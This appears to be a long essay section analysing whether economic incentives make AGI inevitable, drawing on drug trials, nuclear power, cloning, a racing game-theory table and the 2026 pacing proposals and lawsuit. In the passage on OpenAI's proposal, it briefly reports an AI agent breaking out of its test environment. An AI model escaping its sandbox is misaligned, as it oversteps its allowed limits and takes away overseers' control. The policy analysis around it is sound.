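Waiting also discouraged privately funded trials more than publicly funded ones. All six drugs that American regulators had approved for preventing cancer had relied on either surrogate endpoints or publicly funded trials. Budish and colleagues estimated that the delays led to the loss of about 890,000 years of life among Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 alone.

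They could not tell how much of this came from impatience and how much from patents. An American drug patent lasts 20 years, usually starting when the company discovers the drug, so an 18-year trial leaves about two years of protected sales. AI companies should have the same problem if impatience explains most of the effect, but if patents do, the effect tells us little about AI, where companies rely mainly on secrecy and speed.

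A race can make companies even more impatient. Suppose a company discounts future profits at 10 percent a year. A dollar of profit in fifteen years is worth about 22 cents today. If the company also thinks there is a 10 percent chance each year that a rival will reach AGI and take the market, that dollar is worth only 5 cents, while a dollar in two years is worth 67 cents. So a company that believes AGI is close has less reason to fund a slow, fundamental alternative, even if the fast approach later turns out to be missing something.

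Benchmarks play much the same role in AI as surrogate endpoints do in medicine. They give researchers a quick result to aim for, and research tends to go where quick results are available. A programming benchmark takes hours to run, but finding out whether a model can learn a job over six months takes six months. Blood counts worked as a surrogate endpoint for leukemia because they predict survival. It is much less certain that scores on today's benchmarks predict progress towards AGI, and companies may neglect the abilities that take longest to measure.

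### How narrow AI research has become

Several studies suggest that AI research became narrower as companies did more of it. In 2020 Joel Klinger, Juan Mateos-Garcia and Konstantinos Stathoulopoulos analysed AI papers posted online and found that the variety of topics had stopped growing. Papers with company authors were less varied than those from universities but more influential, and concentrated on deep learning, which trains large neural networks on a lot of data. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in 2023 that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs in North America went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. Companies also built nearly all the largest models.

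Existing hardware can also favor current approaches over new ones. Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued in 2020 that an idea may succeed because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better. Neural networks went decades without suitable chips. Developers have now spent hundreds of billions of dollars on chips that run transformers very well, so a new approach that needs different calculations starts at a serious disadvantage.

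However, a field can narrow for good reasons. Arrow recommended funding a wide variety of approaches at the start, when nobody knows much, and then gradually dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. Neural networks have beaten other methods at one task after another since 2012, so researchers had good reason to move towards them. The risk is that companies narrow too early or all in the same way. The National Research Council warns that competition can lead companies to follow overly similar research strategies and neglect other valuable work. A manager who backs the same approach as everyone else is also less likely to be blamed if it fails.

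François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, said in a June 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by perhaps five to ten years. He thought its success had led the top laboratories to stop publishing their research, and that enthusiasm for language models had drawn people and money away from other AI research.

Later events weakened the second half of this complaint. Six months later, OpenAI's o3 did so well on Chollet's own puzzles that he called the result an important leap in AI's ability to adapt to new tasks. The new method was training models to reason at length before answering, and competing companies had found and developed it themselves. Chollet can fairly say that this supports his view that larger models alone were not enough, but it also shows that companies were still exploring, at least close to their existing approach. His complaint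 about secrecy is stronger, because researchers outside the leading companies now learn much less about how the best models work, which makes it harder for them to suggest alternatives.

The economist Daron Acemoglu, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024, objects that the AI industry puts too much effort into replacing workers and too little into giving electricians, nurses and teachers better information. With Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo, he calculated that the United States takes at least 25 percent of income from labour in tax but only about 5 percent of income from software and equipment, which encourages companies to automate even when a machine is hardly better than a person. He also argues that the direction of technology is a choice, and that different policies and priorities would lead to different inventions.

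Acemoglu's argument mostly supports the claim that profit rewards AGI. If taxes and business culture favour automation beyond what is good for society, they also favour machines that could do a person's whole job. His 2024 estimate of AI's economic value is harder to square with the claim that AGI is inevitable. He expected AI to be profitable for only about 5 percent of work tasks within ten years, and to raise productivity by no more than 0.66 percent in total. Companies that discovered this would have little reason to keep spending. But he based the estimate on studies of early chatbots, and it is probably far too low because models have improved so much since then.

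### Money for other approaches

Investors have given large sums to laboratories that reject or doubt the leading approach. Ilya Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, when investors valued it at $32 billion. Yann LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. The following month, Ineffable Intelligence raised about $1.1 billion. Its founder, David Silver, led the DeepMind team behind AlphaGo, which beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. He wants to build systems that learn from their own experience instead of from human writing.

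None of the three had a product on sale when it raised this money. That is hard to reconcile with a simple reading of Arrow, in which private investors avoid basic research because they can't own the results. Part of the explanation may be that investors are also buying a share of a rare team. In 2025 Meta reportedly tried to buy Safe Superintelligence, and when Sutskever refused, it hired his co-founder and chief executive, Daniel Gross. A laboratory can therefore be worth a lot to its investors without discovering anything, although Gross's move also shows how easily a company can lose knowledge when people leave.

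The three companies raised about $5 billion between them, far less than the leading approach receives. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 alone. The three companies' funding also depended on their founders' fame, and a young researcher with an equally good but unfashionable idea would have had much more trouble raising money. Their methods are also less independent than they appear, because all three founders made their names with neural networks. If AGI needs something that neural networks can't provide, all three companies could fail along with OpenAI and Anthropic.

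Still, a few billion dollars can pay for a lot of exploration. Hinton's programme at CIFAR kept neural network research going on a tiny fraction of that. If a small laboratory found a better method, the large companies could copy it or buy the laboratory, and quickly give the method far more computing power. The shortage of money for alternatives is therefore more likely to delay a good idea than to prevent it, unless the idea needs a very large experiment to show that it works.

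### General models against narrow products

Companies might also earn more from AI that does a few things cheaply and dependably than from AGI. *Practical/economic reasons why companies might not want to build AGI systems*, an online comment written when a billion parameters counted as a large model, gives several reasons. Most businesses that used machine learning preferred simple models, and competent data scientists used complicated ones only when simple ones wouldn't do. Developers can test a narrow system on the tasks it is meant for, but nobody knows how to test a system meant to do anything. And most companies could combine ordinary software with human employees, who already supply general intelligence.

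The point about testing still holds, since models get inconsistent results on Humanity's First Exam, the Google researchers' test of easy questions. The point about simple models has held up much less well. In March 2023 Bloomberg announced a language model for finance, trained on a huge collection of financial documents. Later that year, researchers found that GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did better on several financial tests. AI developers now earn most of their money from general models that customers adapt to their own work with instructions and documents.

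If a general model costs $5 billion to develop and a narrow one costs $20 million, the general model is cheaper once it can replace more than 250 narrow ones, and the US government's database of occupations lists about a thousand kinds of job, each with many tasks. But running costs can favour the narrow model. If a general model answers a routine question for two cents and a narrow one does so for a tenth of a cent, a company with a billion questions a year would save $19 million annually by using the narrow one, almost as much as it cost to develop. However, developers can make cheap, narrow models by distilling a general one, so even a market full of small models may depend on a large one.

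Another argument for ambitious AI is that the last step of automation can be worth much more than the earlier ones, which gives companies a strong reason not to stop at tools that assist people. Barnett and colleagues' room-cleaning example illustrates this. Suppose a cleaner earns $160 a day and a robotic arm lets them clean 16 rooms instead of eight. The cleaner's wages still add $10 to the cost of each room, however good the arm becomes, and cleaning 1,000 rooms a day still takes 63 people. A robot that works alone removes both the wage cost and the need for cleaners.

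This is a persuasive argument for autonomy but not for generality. A robot that cleans rooms by itself needn't be able to read a contract or learn chess. Companies could, in principle, automate one job after another with separate systems and never build AGI. They could also combine several narrow systems to do a complicated job. One system could propose business plans, for example, while a second estimated their profits and a third checked whether they were legal.

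Defenders of the claim need a further argument about cost to get from full automation to AGI. Many jobs employ few people, change often, or leave little data to train on, and building a separate system for each would be too expensive. A system that learns new work as quickly as a person does could do all of them. Companies might then build a general system that no customer had asked for, because it was the cheapest way to supply the many specific things customers did want. A similar argument applies to combinations of narrow systems. Somebody has to design the combination and fix it when the work changes, and that person becomes the bottleneck as the parts get faster.

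This argument is plausible, and sales so far support it, but people have often misjudged which abilities a task requires. Many once assumed that a machine would need broad understanding to play chess well or drive through a city, but much narrower systems now do both. Some jobs that seem to need an adaptable person may likewise need only narrow software and a good database.

Some of the abilities that current AI still lacks would also be more profitable than others. Employers would pay a great deal for a model that learned on the job and rarely made mistakes, so developing those abilities for profit would also bring developers closer to AGI. Employers have less reason to pay for the last few abilities on a list like the one Hendrycks and colleagues use, if those abilities are rarely needed at work. Profit also depends on how much a system costs to run. A system that matched a well-educated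 adult at everything but cost $200 an hour to run would be AGI, but it would lose most bookkeeping work to a person who charged $40.

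## How laws, agreements and refusals change the reward

How much a company can earn from AGI depends on government rules. Contract and trade-secret law affect how easily rivals can copy its models, liability law determines who pays for accidents, and safety rules can keep a product off the market. Competition law limits the agreements a company can make with its rivals. Governments can raise, reduce or remove the reward for AGI by changing these rules.

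Even the prospect of a law can have this effect. In the earlier example of a search that costs $1 trillion a year, investors pursuing a $20 trillion prize kept going for 8.5 years and had a 40 percent chance of success. If they thought there was a 50 percent chance that governments would ban the sale of AGI, the expected prize would fall to $10 trillion and they would never start.

Liability is a weak deterrent because a company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose AGI had a 5 percent chance of causing $100 trillion of damage. A developer that had to pay for all of it would value the prize at $15 trillion, and the search would last about 18 months with a 10 percent chance of success. But a company worth $1 trillion has an expected loss of only $50 billion, which hardly affects its decision.

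Governments have also used liability law to encourage technologies. In 1957 the United States capped what the nuclear industry would have to pay for a reactor accident, because companies were unwilling to build reactors without a cap. The fund that protected vaccine makers from lawsuits after 1986 had a similar purpose, and Finkelstein found that it helped increase the number of clinical trials.

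In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that nothing about AI's future is inevitable, because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. People who think AGI is inevitable doubt that governments could resist a reward as large as AGI's for long.

### When restraint is supposed to fail

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize accept that societies have held back nuclear power and human cloning. They think restraint can work if a technology has good substitutes, as nuclear power does in coal and gas, or if its advantages would take decades to arrive, as they would with cloning. If a technology offers quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages, they expect efforts to prevent it to fail, and they give nuclear weapons as the model case.

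They also cite three failed attempts to control a technology. Catholic monarchies could not contain the printing press, Britain could not keep its industrial machinery from reaching other countries, and American restrictions on strong encryption collapsed within five years in the 1990s. All three technologies already existed, so these cases show how hard it is to stop a known design from spreading, but nobody has a design for AGI yet.

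Drago objects that the test narrows the essay's thesis. Earlier, the thesis was that technologies appear almost spontaneously once their preconditions exist, but under the test only those with a decisive advantage do. The narrower claim is more believable, and it also means AGI is unstoppable only if its advantages arrive quickly, which is less certain if AGI is expensive to run or employers are slow to adopt it.

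### Human cloning

Dolly the sheep, born in Scotland in 1996, was the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, and the only lamb born from 277 attempts. In 2018 Chinese scientists reported two cloned monkeys, after implanting 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Companies now clone dogs and horses for paying customers, but nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby. Dozens of countries ban human reproductive cloning, though the United States has no federal law against it and the 2005 United Nations declaration against human cloning is not binding.

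There was never much money in human cloning. Most couples who can't conceive have better options, such as in vitro fertilization or donated eggs. A company that cloned a great scientist would have to wait 25 years for a result, and at a discount rate of 10 percent, a dollar received then is worth 9 cents today. The clone would also be free to work for someone else. Barnett and colleagues are right that cloning is weak evidence about technologies with large, immediate rewards. But it does show that scientists and doctors in many countries can keep up a taboo for thirty years without a binding treaty.

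Gene editing shows the limits of such a taboo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison. The punishment probably deterred others, but the first edited babies had already been born. One defector would also be enough to create AGI. But with current methods, a company trying to build it needs enormous data centres, which are much harder to hide than a fertility clinic.

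### Nuclear power

American utilities ordered about 250 reactors and cancelled nearly half of them. Stricter safety rules, especially after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, made reactors slower and more expensive to build. But demand for electricity was growing more slowly than utilities had expected, interest rates were high, and coal was cheap. The American retreat from nuclear power was therefore partly a refusal and partly an ordinary business decision.

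France had little coal, oil or gas of its own. It began building reactors on a huge scale in 1974 and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from them. Barnett and colleagues' test would predict this difference between the two countries.

Germany's closure of its last three reactors in April 2023 is harder for them to explain, because it came during an energy crisis, when a working reactor was extremely valuable. Substitutes existed, but they were expensive. So a rich country can turn down a large and immediate economic gain for political reasons.

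The world as a whole has not given up nuclear power, and its reactors generated more electricity in 2024 than in any earlier year. That year Microsoft agreed to buy twenty years of power from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island so that its owner could reopen it. The reactor had closed in 2019 because it was losing money, and demand from data centres made it worth running again.

### Nuclear weapons

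In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but today nine do. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. The world's stock has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to roughly 12,000. Several countries that could have built a bomb relied on American protection instead. The United States offered that protection partly to stop its allies from building bombs, so a government created what Barnett and colleagues could call a substitute.

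In the Newsweek opinion piece *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, Fauchet (2026) cites the fact that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 as a reason to think a global AI agreement is possible. That record is encouraging, but it shows restraint in using a weapon. The inevitability claim is about whether someone will build AGI, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons came 23 years after the first bomb was built.

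The journalist Garrison Lovely argued in the Guardian in July 2025 that AGI is not inevitable because technology results from deliberate choices. His example was the first atomic bomb, which the United States rushed to build in the mistaken belief that Germany was ahead. He quoted the historian Philip Zelikow, who was unsure when, or even whether, anyone would have built one otherwise. Zelikow's doubt about the timing is persuasive, but his doubt that anyone would have built one at all is much less so, because physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939 and both Britain and the Soviet Union had started work of their own.

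The bomb is also a strange precedent for an argument about markets, because no private investor paid for it and no company could have sold it freely.

### Valuable things people have left alone

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists about ten kinds of valuable technology that people appear to have slowed or avoided out of concern for safety or ethics. They include genetically modified food, geoengineering and several kinds of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing about 500,000 people a year worldwide.

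Most laws, agreements and refusals only delay a technology. In 1974 biologists paused some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the following year they agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar in California. By 1978 the young company Genentech had used the technique to make human insulin. The pause probably made the work safer, and it delayed the industry very little.

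Grace's most useful point is that economic incentives are finite and can be outweighed, though people who see a strong incentive to build AI often treat it as irresistible. Penicillin shows that even a huge, immediate reward may not be enough. Alexander Fleming noticed the mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, while about 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial diseases. The delay came from neglect rather than a decision to hold back.

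She also argues that AI likely to destroy the world would be worthless to whoever built it, so no economic force favours building it. That is true of a developer who knows the danger, but developers disagree about it, and if ten companies each make their own estimate, the one with the lowest estimate will go ahead. Amy, in *Why is AGI/ASI Inevitable?*, asked other forum users why people couldn't just decide not to build AGI, and one replied that everyone able to build it would have to refrain. If ten developers each had an independent 90 percent chance of refraining, there would be a 35 percent chance that all ten did.

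Companies' choices need not be independent. A law can bind every company in a country, and very few firms make the most advanced chips and the machines needed to produce them, so restrictions on those firms would affect nearly every developer at once. These restrictions would become less effective if better methods let companies build AGI with far fewer chips.

### Steering instead of stopping

Drago favours differential technological development over stopping AI. *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) describes this as holding back dangerous technologies while speeding up those that improve safety. Drago's main example is renewable energy. Government subsidies kept the solar and wind industries in business until they could compete with coal.

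Solar power is strong evidence that policy can change which technology is profitable. The cost of solar electricity fell by almost 90 percent in the 2010s, largely because subsidies had created a market in which manufacturers learned to make panels cheaply. It is weaker evidence that a better alternative gets rid of the original. Renewables supply about a third of the world's electricity, not close to half as Drago writes, and the world burned more coal in 2024 than in any previous year.

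Drago would like AI developers to build tools that make workers more productive, and he expects people to pay a lot for anything that keeps them employable. He thinks developers should build these tools now, while most people still have wages to spend. He also sees hope in top researchers, who are scarce and can refuse to work on replacing people. One reportedly turned down a billion-dollar offer from Meta, but then accepted about $1.5 billion. Refusals like that make research more expensive but don't prevent it, and they will matter less if AI takes over more of the work.

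Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, makes a broader objection to Barnett and colleagues. He concedes that humanity coordinates poorly today, but thinks it could improve and then deliberately choose which technologies to develop. He sees a race between people building tools for coordination and people building machines to replace human labour. One critic replied that better coordination might take 100 to 500 years, while AI's effects will arrive in 10 to 50. Governments may sometimes move faster than that, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came 23 years after the first atomic bomb, but even that pace would be too slow if AGI arrives in three years.

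### How long a refusal has to last

A ban that delays AGI by twenty years would refute the claim that AGI is certain to arrive soon. People would have to keep refusing to build it to refute the claim that someone eventually will. If a ban has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year, it has only an 8 percent chance of lasting fifty years. If the yearly chance is 1 percent, it has a 61 percent chance. Few bans on profitable technologies have lasted fifty years.

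Delay can still change the final result. A government could use the time to make AGI safer, to supply substitutes, or to build institutions that make it easier to keep refusing AGI for another twenty years. A technology that arrives later may also be governed by different laws and controlled by different people, though Barnett and colleagues treat the date as the only thing people can change.

### Why one company hesitates to slow down alone

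Leaders of AI companies have talked about shared safety standards for years, but in September 2026 several of them backed a coordinated slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on September 12 for slower improvement of AI models so that safety work could catch up, and argued that commercial incentives make the risks worse. He also warned that not building AI would leave it to authoritarian powers.

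A simple example shows the difficulty. Two equally good companies compete for a prize of $1 trillion, which an AI catastrophe would wipe out. The chance of catastrophe is 20 percent if both race, 18 percent if only one does, and 5 percent if neither does. A company that races against a slower rival has an 80 percent chance of finishing first. Each company's expected prize is then:

| | Rival slows down | Rival races |
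|---|---|---|
| Company slows down | $475 billion | $164 billion |
| Company races | $656 billion | $400 billion |

Two competitors would both be better off slowing down together than racing, yet each does better by racing, no matter what the other does. Fauchet is referring to this problem when he writes that voluntary limits reward whoever ignores them.

An expected penalty of more than $236 billion for racing would make slowing down the better choice for each company, whatever its rival did. Between $181 billion and $236 billion, each company would slow down only if it trusted the other to do so. The expected penalty depends on the chance of being caught as well as the size of the fine. If inspectors caught only half of all violations, the fine would need to exceed $472 billion, but if they caught 90 percent, about $262 billion would be enough. An agreement therefore depends heavily on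 whether companies can measure what their rivals are doing.

### The proposals of late 2026

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. They wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

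*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's proposal named no first limit, inspector or penalty. OpenAI also said that when an AI agent broke out of its test environment in September, the company paused work on its strongest models "at a real competitive cost". Without a penalty for rivals, the proposal wouldn't remove this disadvantage of slowing down alone.

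Even a perfectly enforced version might not prevent AGI, because the limits apply to systems more capable than people, and AGI only has to match a well-educated adult. The same post calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

OpenAI's suggested yardstick is perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed the week before. If $L$ is a model's loss, the measure of how badly it predicts text, then

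$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L}.$$

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. Chinchilla's estimated loss of 1.94 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7, and the loss of 1.81 for a model trained with a hundred times the computing power corresponds to about 6.1. A limit on perplexity would also cover improvements from more efficient methods, which a limit on computing power would not. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures and acknowledged, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), that they give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position.

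Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's figures too and offered to collaborate, but argued that loss alone is a poor basis for a limit. It measures only the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve science problems and write code. Companies could game the measure, and would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning. One of the two companies in the example could then race while appearing to slow down.

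Better inspection might help. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei now wants laws that require such evaluators and set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Laws could also bind companies that would never accept these measures voluntarily.

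Karpf doubts that the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that froze the current ranking would benefit Anthropic more than its rivals, so the rivals have a reason to refuse one even if they share Anthropic's fears.

### The antitrust suit and the White House

Six days after Amodei's first essay, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the subscribers argue that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement when they publicly endorsed a slowdown on the same day, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to the companies asking Congress for regulation. To win, they will have to show that these public statements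 amounted to an agreement.

Whatever the court decides, the suit gives companies a reason not to coordinate a slowdown. A company that slows down alone breaks no antitrust law but loses ground to its rivals. If it arranges for them to slow down too, it keeps its position but risks paying damages, which American law triples in private antitrust cases. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver covering safety talks, while Altman said companies needn't wait for one. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, since companies that are allowed to agree on a slowdown can also use the agreement to keep prices up.

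The simplest solution would be for the government to set the limits itself, but President Donald Trump has shown little interest in that. In September he told the United Nations that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). Reports differ on what he told Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) describes him as opposing robust regulation in general, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", which leaves more room for American rules. He also said that AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management.

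For now, his position makes going on alone more attractive. A company has less reason to fear a penalty for racing, and its investors can worry less that a future law will take away the reward. But the same government is willing to intervene in the AI market to keep China from catching up. It had just moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced AI chips.

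### Governments that want AGI themselves

States can also reward AGI development where the market offers too little. OpenAI noted in its November proposal that countries have a growing security interest in developing the most capable systems. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme to reach AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

A government might fund AGI research without expecting a profit. Suppose private investors value AGI at $20 trillion, and a government thinks that getting it before a rival is worth another $30 trillion. In the earlier example, a prize of $50 trillion extends the search from 8.5 years to 22 and raises the chance of success from 40 to 62.5 percent. If private funding collapsed, a government that feared its rival might continue the search. The chance of success would still be capped at 70 percent, because a government cannot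 make an infeasible method work.

Governments have so far been minor customers. In 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Their combined value is less than 0.2 percent of the roughly $500 billion that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta planned to invest in 2026.

Drago uses the Apollo programme to show how far a government can push a technology outside normal economic incentives. The programme put people on the Moon within a decade and gave makers of integrated circuits an important early market. Political interest faded soon after the United States beat the Soviet Union. NASA's share of federal spending fell from more than 4 percent in 1966 to about 1 percent in 1975, and nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972. A government that wanted AGI mainly to beat a rival could similarly lose interest if the rival gave up or the two agreed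 to stop.
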